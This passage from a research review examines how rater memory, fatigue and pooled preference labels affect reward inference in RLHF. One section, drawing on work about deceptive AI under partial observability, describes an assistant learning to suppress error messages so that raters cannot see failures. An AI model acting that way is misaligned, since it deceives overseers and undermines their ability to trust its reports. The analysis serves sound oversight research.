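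To show such an effect, a researcher has to connect the label with something the rater saw before. For the greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100, a researcher would want to know whether the 10 came just after an excellent response and the 100 after a terrible one. Ghafouri and colleagues define a test in which a rater sees the same two responses in both orders, but in their experiments they test only repeats and changes of wording.

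Even the exact repeats in PRISM may have had different contexts, because its raters scored responses within conversations. One rater scored the same polite reply to a thank-you at 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. If the earlier advice was better in the conversation where the reply scored 100, that score might partly reflect the advice. That would be a memory effect if the designer wanted a score for the reply alone, but reasonable behaviour if they wanted a score for how the conversation was going.

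Ghafouri and colleagues also consider whether inattention explains the inconsistencies. They point out that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. This is decent evidence that carelessness isn't the whole explanation, but an attentive person can still be swayed by the previous item or be unsure.

### Hidden repeats that mostly kept their labels

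*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether labels drift. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than", a phrase that has become much more common in language technology papers, as annoying, legitimate or unsure. They labelled them in two batches of 500 on different days, and each saw the items in a different random order. In each batch, 40 items from early in a rater's order came back later under new identifiers, so that the rater wouldn't know they were repeats.

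The first rater gave 61 of the 80 repeats the same label as before, and the second gave 67. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first rater changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. Neither rater clearly moved towards harsher labels.

The match rates of 76% and 84% are only modestly above what chance would produce. Each rater called about 80% of the uses from 2026 papers legitimate, so two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions would match about two-thirds of the time. The repeats also included few items labelled "annoying", so only a large change in how readily a rater applied that label would have shown up.

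As a second test, the researchers split each rater's items into fifths by labelling order and calculated the share marked as annoying in each. The shares were 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8% for the first rater, and 5%, 6%, 8%, 6% and 9% for the second. The second rater's rate rose between the two batches but was flat within each. A third set of items, which the raters labelled later, makes these results harder to interpret. The table compares uses from 2026 papers only.

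| Rater | First batch | Second batch | Later set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.5% annoying | 11.6% | 17.9% |
| Second | 5.6% annoying | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The two raters' rates changed at different times, and the second rater's rate fell again, whereas both should have kept rising if the task simply made people more irritable. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that the first rater became more sensitive to the phrase. That rater reported growing annoyance during the first two batches, when their rate for these papers barely changed, so a rater's sense of drifting may not match what happens to their labels. The later set also included text by GPT models, so the surrounding items may have affected either rater.

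The researchers ran one test of whether individual items affected later labels. Six uses were especially blatant, because they rejected an alternative that no author would admit to. If seeing one of these had put a rater in a bad mood, the rater should have labelled more of the next five items "annoying". The first rater marked 9% of those items as annoying, compared with 11% of the others, and the second marked 5%, compared with 9%. But six blatant uses give at most 30 following items per rater, so the test would usually miss even an increase from 10% to 20%. The researchers acknowledge this limitation in general terms.

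They also suggest that a rater's standard may depend on how common a category has recently been, citing a 2018 study by Levari and colleagues. That study found that when examples of a category become rare, people start to include things they would previously have left out. Warnings and incentives didn't prevent this. Here the share of uses from 2026 papers, which were far more likely to annoy, rose from 70% in the first batch to 80% in the second. If the same effect applied here, the raters should have become less willing to call a use annoying, but the second rater became more willing.

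The study is a useful counterexample to the assumption that long labelling sessions always change people's standards. But its only two raters were authors who expected the newer papers to annoy them more. They also judged annoyance at a phrase, shown with a sentence of context on either side, rather than preference between answers, and this takes much less reading than comparing four chatbot responses.

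### What people remember when the past matters

None of these studies shows what a rater's memory contains. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues studied the contents of memory in a task that requires people to use past experience. Participants repeatedly chose one of four options, each of which gave between 1 and 100 points. Each option's reward drifted independently over time, so participants had to keep track of which one was currently best. The researchers analysed more than 600,000 choices by 862 people.

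Psychologists usually explain such choices with a simple learning model, which stores one expected value for each option and updates it after every payment:

new value = old value + α × (payment − old value),

where α is between 0 and 1. If a person expects 50 points, receives 81 and has an α of 0.3, the new value is 59.3. Older payments fade, much as in the myopic rater's decaying total.

The best model of this kind also included gradual forgetting of the options not chosen and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. It correctly predicted 60.6% of choices by people whose data weren't used to fit it, compared with 25% for guessing. A recurrent neural network, which can keep a much more detailed summary of the past, correctly predicted 68.3%.

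The researchers then tested whether the simple model had failed because of its update rule. They kept its memory, which held one value per option and a record of the last choice, but let neural networks learn any rule for updating each. This raised the accuracy only to 60.8%, which wasn't a significant improvement. In bounded-memory terms, changing δ without changing the memory states made almost no difference. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that a successful model needs several flexible memory variables that can represent the past in more detail.

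This is a reason to doubt that a single fading number, such as a mood or a running average of recent quality, adequately models what raters carry from one item to the next. It doesn't mean that human memory is unbounded or that the network's internal state resembles a person's. Part of the network's advantage may come from recognising what kind of player someone is from their earlier choices, which doesn't require the player to remember more.

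The task also differs from rating because participants couldn't see what the options would pay, so they could do well only by using the past. A rater can see the item on the screen and usually has no reason to think about the previous one. The experiment shows what people can remember when they need to, but it doesn't measure how much those memories affect ratings when raters should ignore them.

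### Telling fatigue, learning and a changed mix apart

Studies have shown that labels in crowdsourced language tasks can depend on unrelated earlier items, that feedback can depend on a learner's earlier behaviour, and that people sometimes give the same AI response very different scores. None of them shows that an unrelated item changed someone's preference between two AI responses. Fatigue could plausibly make preference labels worse too, but the fall in agreement among three students is weak evidence for this.

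Suppose a rater marks 10% of responses as poor in the morning and 20% in the afternoon. They may be tired and less patient, they may have learned to spot more faults, or the afternoon's responses may be worse. Hidden repeats can help separate these explanations if some appear late in the same session and others after a night's rest.

| Cause of the rise | Morning item repeated that afternoon | Morning item repeated the next morning |
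|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Rater is more likely to mark it as poor | Label returns to normal |
| Learning | Rater is more likely to mark it as poor | Change remains |
| Worse responses in the afternoon | Label stays the same | Label stays the same |

Fatigue could also make labels more random without making them harsher. The designer would see more changes in both directions, and fewer after a break. Learning should bring the labels closer to those of an experienced rater, whereas a new bad habit would persist without bringing them closer. Changes in the guidelines can also look like learning, so the designer has to keep the guidelines fixed or record when they change.

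Giving each rater a different random order removes the link between time of day and the mix of responses, but it doesn't show whether the mix itself changes the rater's standard, as the study by Levari and colleagues suggests it might. To test that, a designer could have two groups of raters label the same test items, placed among mostly good responses for one group and mostly poor ones for the other.

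Assigning breaks at random would test fatigue better than comparing raters who choose when to rest. The three students chose their own hours, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of a long gap from the effect of the coursework that filled it. Starting different raters on different batches would also have helped. Agreement would then have dropped on the same batches if the tweets caused the drop, and late in each rater's work if a change in the raters caused it.

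To test for carry-over between neighbouring items, the designer can randomly choose whether a good or a bad response comes just before a test comparison. If a bad response raises the probability of choosing response A in the comparison from 50% to 60%, an experiment needs about 390 independent labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. The labels should also come from many raters, since hundreds of labels from two or three people would mostly show how those people behave.

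## Which preferences can be recovered from a rater who forgets?

A designer who knows what a rater forgets, and how the rater fills in the missing information, can learn a lot about the rater's preferences from their labels. The designer learns much less if they have to infer both the rater's memory and preferences from those same labels.

### When the designer knows the rater's memory

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied raters who can't see everything, such as a user who gives ChatGPT a thumbs up without seeing the web pages ChatGPT read. Their rater assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened out of sight, then judges the item by its expected return, where the return is the total value of what really happened.

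Suppose an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees a log that doesn't mention one of the programs. The rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the program, which has a return of 0, and a 20% chance that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, which has a return of −5. The expected return is −1. The rater compares items with the Bradley–Terry formula, using expected returns in place of true ones. The rater's beliefs can be wrong, but the same log must always lead to the same beliefs.

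If the rater sees everything, unlimited comparisons fix every item's return up to a constant, which has no effect on which behaviour is best.

If the rater misses something, the labels depend on the true returns only through the expected ones. Let B be the belief map, which turns a list of true returns into a list of expected returns. Lang and colleagues prove that a set of returns fits the labels exactly when it equals the true returns plus a constant plus a member of

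ker B ∩ im Γ.

The first part, ker B, contains every change to the returns that B sends to zero because its increases and decreases cancel out in the rater's expectations. The second part, im Γ, contains the returns you can get by adding up a reward for each situation. Lang and colleagues call the overlap between the two the ambiguity. More labels can't reduce it, since adding any member of it to the returns leaves the predicted labels the same.

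Lang and colleagues assume a rater with no internal state, so their result has to be extended to cover forgetting. A rater who has forgotten the start of an item is much like one who never saw it, if they fill the gap with a belief about what was there. The designer can then treat the rater's final memory state as the observation. This works only if the rater starts each item afresh and always fills the same gap in the same way.

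What the rater remembers also can't depend on the reward. That rules out the peak-end rule, because which moment counts as the peak depends on the rewards the designer is trying to infer. The decaying total fits if all items have the same length. With two types of step, giving an old step half its weight has the same effect on comparisons as being only 75% sure which type it was.

### Two steps, one of them forgotten

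Suppose each item has two steps, each of type a or b. The rater remembers only the second step and assumes the first was equally likely to be a or b. If they remember an a, they value the item at the average of the returns for aa and ba. The table shows two sets of returns that the designer can't distinguish using this rater's feedback.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Return of aa | 4 | 0 |
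| Return of ba | 0 | 4 |
| Return of ab | 1 | 2 |
| Return of bb | 1 | 0 |
| Rater's value after remembering a | 2 | 2 |
| Rater's value after remembering b | 1 | 1 |

In both cases, the rater prefers items ending in a 73% of the time. The best item is aa in the first set and ba in the second, so a designer would know how the robot should finish but not how it should start. This rater reveals only the difference between the average return for items ending in a and the average for items ending in b, whereas a rater with a perfect memory would reveal three independent differences between the four returns.

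The result changes if the return is r(first) + r(second), so that a step is worth the same in either position. After remembering an a, the rater values the item at r(a) plus the average of r(a) and r(b). After remembering a b, they value it at r(b) plus the same average. The average cancels, so the comparison reveals r(a) − r(b).

A rater with perfect memory would reveal no more, because any two of these items differ in value by 0, 1 or 2 times r(a) − r(b). Suppose the rater prefers items ending in *a* to items ending in *b* in 73% of comparisons, which means *a* is worth 1 more than *b*. The designer can then conclude that *aa* is worth 2 more than *bb*, even though the rater chooses *aa* only 73% of the time instead of the 88% that a difference of 2 would normally produce.

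In Lang and colleagues' terms, there is no ambiguity. Changing r(a) by x and r(b) by y changes the rater's two expected returns by (3x + y)/2 and (x + 3y)/2, and both changes are zero only if x and y are zero. This depends on the assumption that position doesn't matter. If an a could be worth more at the start than at the end, we could recover only its value at the end from the labels.

Each type of step also has to come last in some items. If a robot always begins with a safety check and no recording ends there, the designer can't learn the check's value from the labels. The designer could stop some recordings right after the check. This is harder with a step that belongs at the start, such as the greeting in an email, because a rater may judge it differently when it is out of place.

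Assumptions about the reward help less when value depends on a combination of steps. Suppose a means fetching a key and b means trying a locked door. Neither is worth anything alone, but ab is worth 2. A rater who remembers only the last step values an item ending in b at 1, because it is equally likely to be ab or bb, and values an item ending in a at 0. The rater therefore prefers items ending in b to items ending in a 73% of the time. A designer who assumes that the values of the steps add up will conclude that trying the door is worth 1 more than fetching the key, and the robot will try the door twice without fetching the key.

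A designer who allows for combinations can't tell which explanation is right, because there are several unknown values and only one observed difference. If they knew in advance that single steps were worthless and that only key-then-door could have value, they could recover that value from the 73%. Otherwise, preferences about combinations that span more steps than the rater remembers can't be recovered.

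### The same pattern in software logs

Lang and colleagues' examples also show how much depends on the structure of the reward. In one, an AI assistant installs two programs and can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so a designer can recover only an average of the two outcomes' values from the labels, weighted by the rater's beliefs. If the rater thinks the outcomes are equally likely and the average is 5, the values could be 5 and 5, or 100 and −90. Even a designer who knew the rater's beliefs exactly could pick the wrong pair and train the assistant to hide errors.

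In the other example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging. The rater can't tell a silent success from a skipped installation, but their labels still determine every return up to a constant. The only other change to the returns that wouldn't affect the labels is one that no sum of rewards for individual situations could produce, so assuming that rewards add up removes the ambiguity, as in the two-step example.

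Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew. In four settings, they compared ordinary RLHF, which ignores what the rater can't see, with a version that accounts for the rater's beliefs. The belief-aware version found the best behaviour in three settings, while ordinary RLHF never did. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity led the belief-aware version to the wrong choice. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained there too. They also found a case in which some returns that fit the labels lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does. Knowing how a rater forgets is therefore not always enough to make the learned reward safe.

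### How accurate does the memory model have to be?

The designer will rarely know the rater's beliefs exactly. Suppose that the rater in the two-step example thinks robots tend to repeat themselves, and believes with probability q that the forgotten step matched the one they remember. If the two steps add up, the log odds of choosing an item ending in a over one ending in b are

2q × (r(a) − r(b)).

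Setting q to 0.5 gives the even-odds case. When q is 0, the rater believes every item contains one a and one b, so all items look equally good and the labels carry no information.

If q is really 0.5 and the designer assumes 0.55, they underestimate the difference between a and b by 9%. If q is really 0.05 and they assume 0.10, they underestimate it by half. The same error of 0.05 in q distorts the estimate far more when the labels carry little information. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, in cases without ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, with a bound that loosens as the labels get closer to being ambiguous.

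A more basic problem is also that people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as how scary a story is or whether a piece of code works. Each item has true feature strengths, and the rater has beliefs about them. The rater's score is the sum of the believed strengths, each weighted by how much the rater likes that feature.

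In one of their examples, a child called Alice scores four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting twice story 2's features and score from story 4's leaves one unit of non-linear storytelling and a score of 2, so Alice gives that feature a weight of 2. Substituting this weight into story 2 gives −1 for moral lessons, which in turn gives −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Her scores for four stories are enough to predict her opinion of any story with known features.

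Without story 3, her scores would not depend on scariness. But if the designer already knew that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the designer could still infer that scariness is worth 1. Prior knowledge about the reward can replace a missing label, as it did for the forgotten first step.

Lang and Forré also consider a rater who reviews code and misses a security flaw. If the rater never notices a flaw in any item, a reward that favours flaws fits their scores as well as one that penalises them. Adding one piece of code with an obvious flaw resolves this ambiguity. Suppose the rater gives 3 to working code whose flaw they missed, and −2 to similar code whose flaw they noticed. The flaw is then worth −5, and a designer who knows the rater missed it in the first piece can correct its score to −2.

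The designer can recover all the returns if every item's true features can be built by adding and subtracting the features the rater believed they saw in various items. Recovery is therefore still possible when the rater forgets a feature in most items, if the rater remembers it in a few and the designer knows which ones.

Lang and Forré's main results assume that the rater gives scores, and comparisons can leave more uncertainty. Suppose a rater remembers only the last step, counts forgotten steps as zero, and compares items of different lengths. The rater makes the same choices if a is worth 2 and b is worth 1 as if a is worth −1 and b is worth −2. But the robot should take as many steps as it can in the first case and stop as early as possible in the second. The two sets of values differ only by a constant added to each step, which is harmless when all items have two steps but here determines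 whether longer items are better.

### A model that covers the rater

The designer doesn't need to know exactly which features the rater uses. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it covers the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of returns and scores that the true model allows. If the broader model also leaves no ambiguity, any reward in it that reproduces the rater's scores gives the right returns.

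They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater sees the grid from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower, but also doesn't care how the scene is oriented. The designer's model treats all 16 arrangements of hand and button as different. If the designer also assumes that rotating or reflecting the scene doesn't change the reward, and that only pressing can earn any, the rater's scores determine the returns. Without the assumption about orientation, the designer could raise the reward for pressing in one arrangement and lower it by the same amount in its mirror image without changing any score. In the two-step example, the scores determine the returns if the designer assumes that a step is worth the same in either position.

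A broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so covering is of limited help when the designer is unsure about the rater's memory. Suppose the designer thinks q could be 0.5 or 1. If the log odds of choosing an item ending in a are 2, then a is worth 2 more than b if q is 0.5, and 1 more if q is 1. A model that includes both values of q covers the rater but doesn't determine how much more a is worth than b.

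For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest representing features with the internal activity of a large AI model. The designer would run the model on only what the rater took in and learn reward weights that predict the rater's scores from that activity. The designer would then run the model on the full item and apply the same weights. For the two-step rater, this would mean learning the values of a and b from second steps alone and then using them to score both steps.

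The method is more speculative when the rater saw everything but misunderstood some of it. Lang and Forré suggest telling the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They note that the instruction may change the model's output without changing the internal activity the method depends on. They haven't tested any version of the proposal, and they didn't design either suggestion to imitate forgetting.

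### Inferring a reward from a complete policy

A finite-state controller is the most direct match for a bounded-memory policy. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, inferred rewards from the behaviour of an expert who can't see the full situation, including cases where the designer knows the expert's whole controller. The controller chooses actions much as a rater's feedback policy chooses labels, except that the action depends only on the memory state.

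Choi and Kim assume that the controller is optimal, so no other policy can earn more under the true reward. Each alternative policy therefore gives an inequality that the reward must satisfy. There are infinitely many alternatives, so they compare the controller only with slightly changed versions of itself. For a controller with two memory states, two actions and two observations, their three ways of choosing these versions produce 16, 8 and 4 alternatives.

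Infinitely many rewards can satisfy the inequalities, and a reward of zero for everything always does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Choi and Kim choose the reward under which the expert's controller beats the alternatives by the largest total margin, with a penalty for rewards that have many non-zero values. This is a reasonable way to pick one answer, but the preference for large margins and few non-zero values comes from the designer's taste, not from evidence about the expert.

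Their method recovers less from a complete policy than Lang and colleagues recover from comparisons. A fixed policy shows that one action is at least as good as another but not by how much, while a Boltzmann rater's choice rates show the size of each difference. If the method were applied to labels, it would infer the reward for giving a label, because that is the rater's action, and inferring the reward for the item itself would require a further step.

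The assumption of optimality is a bigger obstacle. If an expert forgets something that would have helped, their controller isn't optimal for what they really want. The method then has to search for a reward under which the forgotten information doesn't matter, so it can wrongly infer that the expert was indifferent to that information.

### Did the rater forget, or not care?

Comparisons can lead to the same mistake. Suppose raters compare two-step sequences in which each step is either a, worth 1, or b, worth 0. One rater values both steps equally but remembers only the second, and assumes the first was equally likely to be a or b. Another remembers both steps but cares only about the second. Both raters prefer a sequence ending in a to one ending in b.

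| Item | Target reward of the forgetful rater | Target reward of the indifferent rater | How often either rater chooses it over bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| ba | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| ab | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 50%, against an identical item |

The forgetful rater and the indifferent rater also make the same choices on every other pair, so even unlimited labels can't distinguish them. But the difference affects what a robot should do. If starting with *a* carries an energy penalty of 0.5, the robot should accept that penalty for the forgetful rater and avoid it for the indifferent one.

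Stopping the recording early can separate forgetting from inattention, but it doesn't separate forgetting from indifference. If the recording stops after the first step, the forgetful rater would prefer a. But an indifferent rater who cares about how things end might also prefer a, since the first step is now the last one they see. To interpret the answer, the designer has to assume something about how a step's value depends on its position.

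### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is very general. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann mention forgetfulness as a result of limited cognitive capacity. A rater's planner would include the memory, the update rule and the label rule.

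Even if the designer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so that more observations can't help, every possible reward is compatible with that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Xing's result about attention has the same form, because defaults can compensate for any choice of rewards.

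Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the designer's AI system does, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner, and show that three absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. Applied to the two-step rater, they would be:

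- The rater wants nothing, and their labels are a fixed habit.
- The rater wants to give exactly the labels they give.
- The rater wants to avoid giving those labels, and always does the opposite of what they want.

These explanations are short because a program can build each one from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. Any correct explanation must also reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than these.

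They also show that an explanation of someone's behaviour barely changes in length when both the reward and the way the person pursues it are reversed. The same behaviour fits a person who wants a reward and pursues it with certain biases, or one who wants the opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. Favouring simpler explanations therefore can't even determine whether a rater likes or dislikes an item.

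Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the reasonable explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. They argue that describing human biases takes a lot of detail. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that individuals sometimes change their minds about what was rational.

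These are decent reasons to doubt that a short program could identify human irrationality, though they depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language. An explanation and its reversal are about equally simple whether or not the conjecture is true, so the argument against simplicity doesn't depend on it.

Choosing the simplest description of a forgetful rater could mislead a designer. "Cares about the last step" is probably shorter than "cares about both steps, remembers only the last, and gives the other even odds", so the designer would conclude that the forgotten step doesn't matter to the rater.

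Armstrong and Mindermann still see hope for inferring preferences. People routinely judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. The researchers call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set that makes inference work. Their result is best read as a reason for designers to state such assumptions, since every successful method has to use some.

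### What each solution assumes

One solution is to specify in advance which biases a person might have. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman took this approach with demonstrations in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the paper used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with specific planning biases, such as looking only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards.

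The same approach could recover both the preference and the rate of forgetting when memory fades. Suppose the designer assumes that the first step has a fraction γ of the second step's weight, and that a step is worth the same in either position. The rater chooses aa over ba 62% of the time (log odds of 0.5) and aa over ab 73% of the time (log odds of 1). The second pair differs only in the last step, so a is worth 1 more than b. The first pair differs only in the first step, where the same difference counts for 0.5, so γ is 0.5.

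This works only because the designer has ruled out a rater who remembers everything but cares half as much about the first step. Both explanations predict the same choices, so if the designer had considered both and given forgetting a prior probability of 90%, it would still be 90% after any number of labels. A structured prior therefore has to include the true bias, along with an assumption about the reward that rules out explaining the same choices by the rater caring less.

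Another solution is to learn the bias from data instead of specifying it in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's planning algorithm. This could infer rewards better than assuming the wrong biases. But it required replacing an exact planner with a trainable one, which worsened reward inference far more than learning the biases improved it. They conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, designers need a compromise between learning biases flexibly and assuming known ones.

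Armstrong and Mindermann describe an anonymous 2019 submission, apparently an earlier version of this work, that relied on two assumptions. One was that the person is close to noisily rational, which rules out someone who always does the opposite of what they want. The other was that the designer can train the planner with supervision, for example on tasks where the reward is known.

For raters, supervision could mean giving them items whose value the designer has set. If the designer tells raters that each a earns a point and they still ignore the first step, they have probably forgotten it. The designer could then use the same memory model to interpret the raters' real preferences, but only if memory works the same way on both kinds of item. People may instead remember what they care about better than what someone told them to count.

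Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both what a person wants and how much computation they can do. For a rater, the budget could be the number of recent steps they remember. Suppose only the last two steps affect the labels, whether items have three steps or five. A two-step memory would explain this, but indifference to the opening step wouldn't, because then the last four steps of a five-step item would matter.

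A rater who cares only about the last two steps would also fit the ratings, so the designer has to assume that earlier steps have no influence because the rater's memory is limited, not because the rater doesn't care about them. The designer also has to know which steps a rater with less memory forgets. If raters forget the middle of an item instead of the start, an estimate based on recent steps will be wrong.

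A stronger assumption is that people make the best use of a limited memory, as in Wilson's and Salant's models. In the two-step example, one bit is enough to remember whether the first step was a or b, and the rater can still see the second step while labelling. So if a rater has a spare bit and can use it without effort, ignoring the first step would mean that they don't care about it. This gives a definite answer, but it could be wrong for someone who uses their memory badly. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the broader idea that biases are efficient uses of limited computation, and think it would be extremely hard to apply in practice.

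*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers people who make mistakes because they are still learning. The paper assumes either that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, or that their behaviour approaches an optimal Boltzmann policy. Under these assumptions, it proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and shows that other guarantees are impossible.

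Assumptions like these could suit a new rater who is getting used to the guidelines, but not one whose memory is permanently too small. If a rater has always forgotten the first step by the time they choose a label, experience won't make that step affect the label.

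## What does a wrong assumption about the rater do to the learned reward?

The most common mistake is to treat labels from many different rater states as if they came from one. A year of pooled comparisons mixes labels from fresh and tired raters, from people who read every word and people who skimmed, and from before and after guideline changes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Their examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week and the standard the rater was applying. A rater's memory state also fits the definition, because a typical dataset contains the responses and the label but not what the rater remembered.

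### Fresh and tired raters in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting Bradley–Terry to such a mixture ranks responses by Borda count. In elections, this rule gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them. In reward learning, a response's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison. The proof assumes unlimited labels, the same number of labels for every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

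At the best fit, the number of wins the formula predicts for each response equals the number it actually had. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the responses that won most often get the highest scores.

Suppose fresh raters give 55% of the labels and rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst. Tired raters give the other 45% and rank them B, C, A, perhaps because A is long and they don't finish reading it.

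| Pair | Fresh raters choose | Tired raters choose | Share of all labels for the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | 55% |
| A or C | A | C | 55% |
| B or C | B | B | 100% |

Each response's win rates sum to 1.10 for A, 1.45 for B and 0.45 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although A beats each of the others in most comparisons. With C's score fixed at 0, the fitted scores are 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B, which imply that A beats B only 37% of the time. As in Xing's three-response example, the fit reverses a pair for which most labels were correct.

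If the target reward is the fresh raters' evaluation, A should come first. B overtakes A once tired raters supply more than a third of the labels, even if they are still a minority. C also affects the result, even though no rater ranks it first, because A would have come out ahead if the designer had compared only A with B.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly a rater feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a few need the information badly. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes a response 1 point worse for 80% of users and 10 points better for the other 20%. Including it makes the response 1.2 points better on average, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out.

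Uneven attention has the same effect. Suppose 20% of raters check the dose in a medical answer and judge the answer worse than its rival by 10, while the other 80% don't check and judge it better by 1. The labels favour the dangerous answer by four to one. Averaging the raters' values would give −1.2, which ranks the answer below its rival but is still far from the target reward of −10.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average value from comparisons alone. For example, if 60% of raters prefer A by 1 point and 40% prefer B, the labels look the same whether the second group prefers B by 1 point or by 5, even though A is better on average in the first case and B in the second.

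Hidden context can also be fairly harmless. If it adds a random amount to the value of each response, independently and from the same distribution, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. A passing mood that randomly makes some responses seem better and others worse would only add noise. Tiredness that always makes long responses seem worse doesn't meet this condition.

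The researchers tested the effect of pooling using HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
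|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They also trained models that give each response a range of scores instead of a single score. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the mixture. A designer could therefore detect the mixture without knowing which standard each rater had used. In another version, judging responses by a pessimistic estimate of their score cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

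This is good evidence that pooling can matter in real preference data, but a fresh rater and a tired one probably differ much less than two opposing sets of instructions. A wide range of scores also shows only that labels conflict, so in the example with A, B and C, the designer would still have to decide whether to trust the fresh raters or the tired ones.

### A shift that more labels don't remove

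Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, follow a bias in raters' states through to the trained model. Suppose that a fraction f of the labels come from raters under strain, and that strain changes the probability of preferring A by δ. If the probability is normally p, the average across all labels is

p + f × δ.

If raters normally choose A 50% of the time, strained raters choose it 65% of the time, and a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, then raters choose A in 53% of the labels overall. Collecting more labels in the same conditions only makes the estimate of that 53% more precise.

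Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may also make similar errors. The researchers correct for this with the Kish design effect, a standard adjustment for surveys in which people come in groups. It divides the number of people by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the group size and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group, to get the equivalent number of independent people. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters who give one label each are equivalent to about 48 independent raters.

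The correlation leaves the average shift at 3 percentage points but raises the standard error from about 1.6 points to 7.2. The shift is now less than half the standard error, instead of almost twice it. Shared conditions can therefore make a bias of the same size harder to detect.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference rate of 53% implies a reward difference of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, between two responses that should have had the same reward. Reinforcement learning can then magnify this difference. For the best policy under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the odds of writing A instead of B are multiplied by

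exp(change in reward difference / penalty strength).

With a penalty strength of 0.1, this factor is about 3.3, so a model that would otherwise write A and B equally often would write A 77% of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, it would write A 53% of the time, which matches the labels. A penalty weaker than 1 therefore exaggerates the raters' bias.

The same shift has a larger effect where raters already mostly agree. Moving a preference rate from 90% to 93% changes the reward difference by 0.39, which multiplies the odds by about 49 when the penalty strength is 0.1. However, strain might affect clear-cut judgements less.

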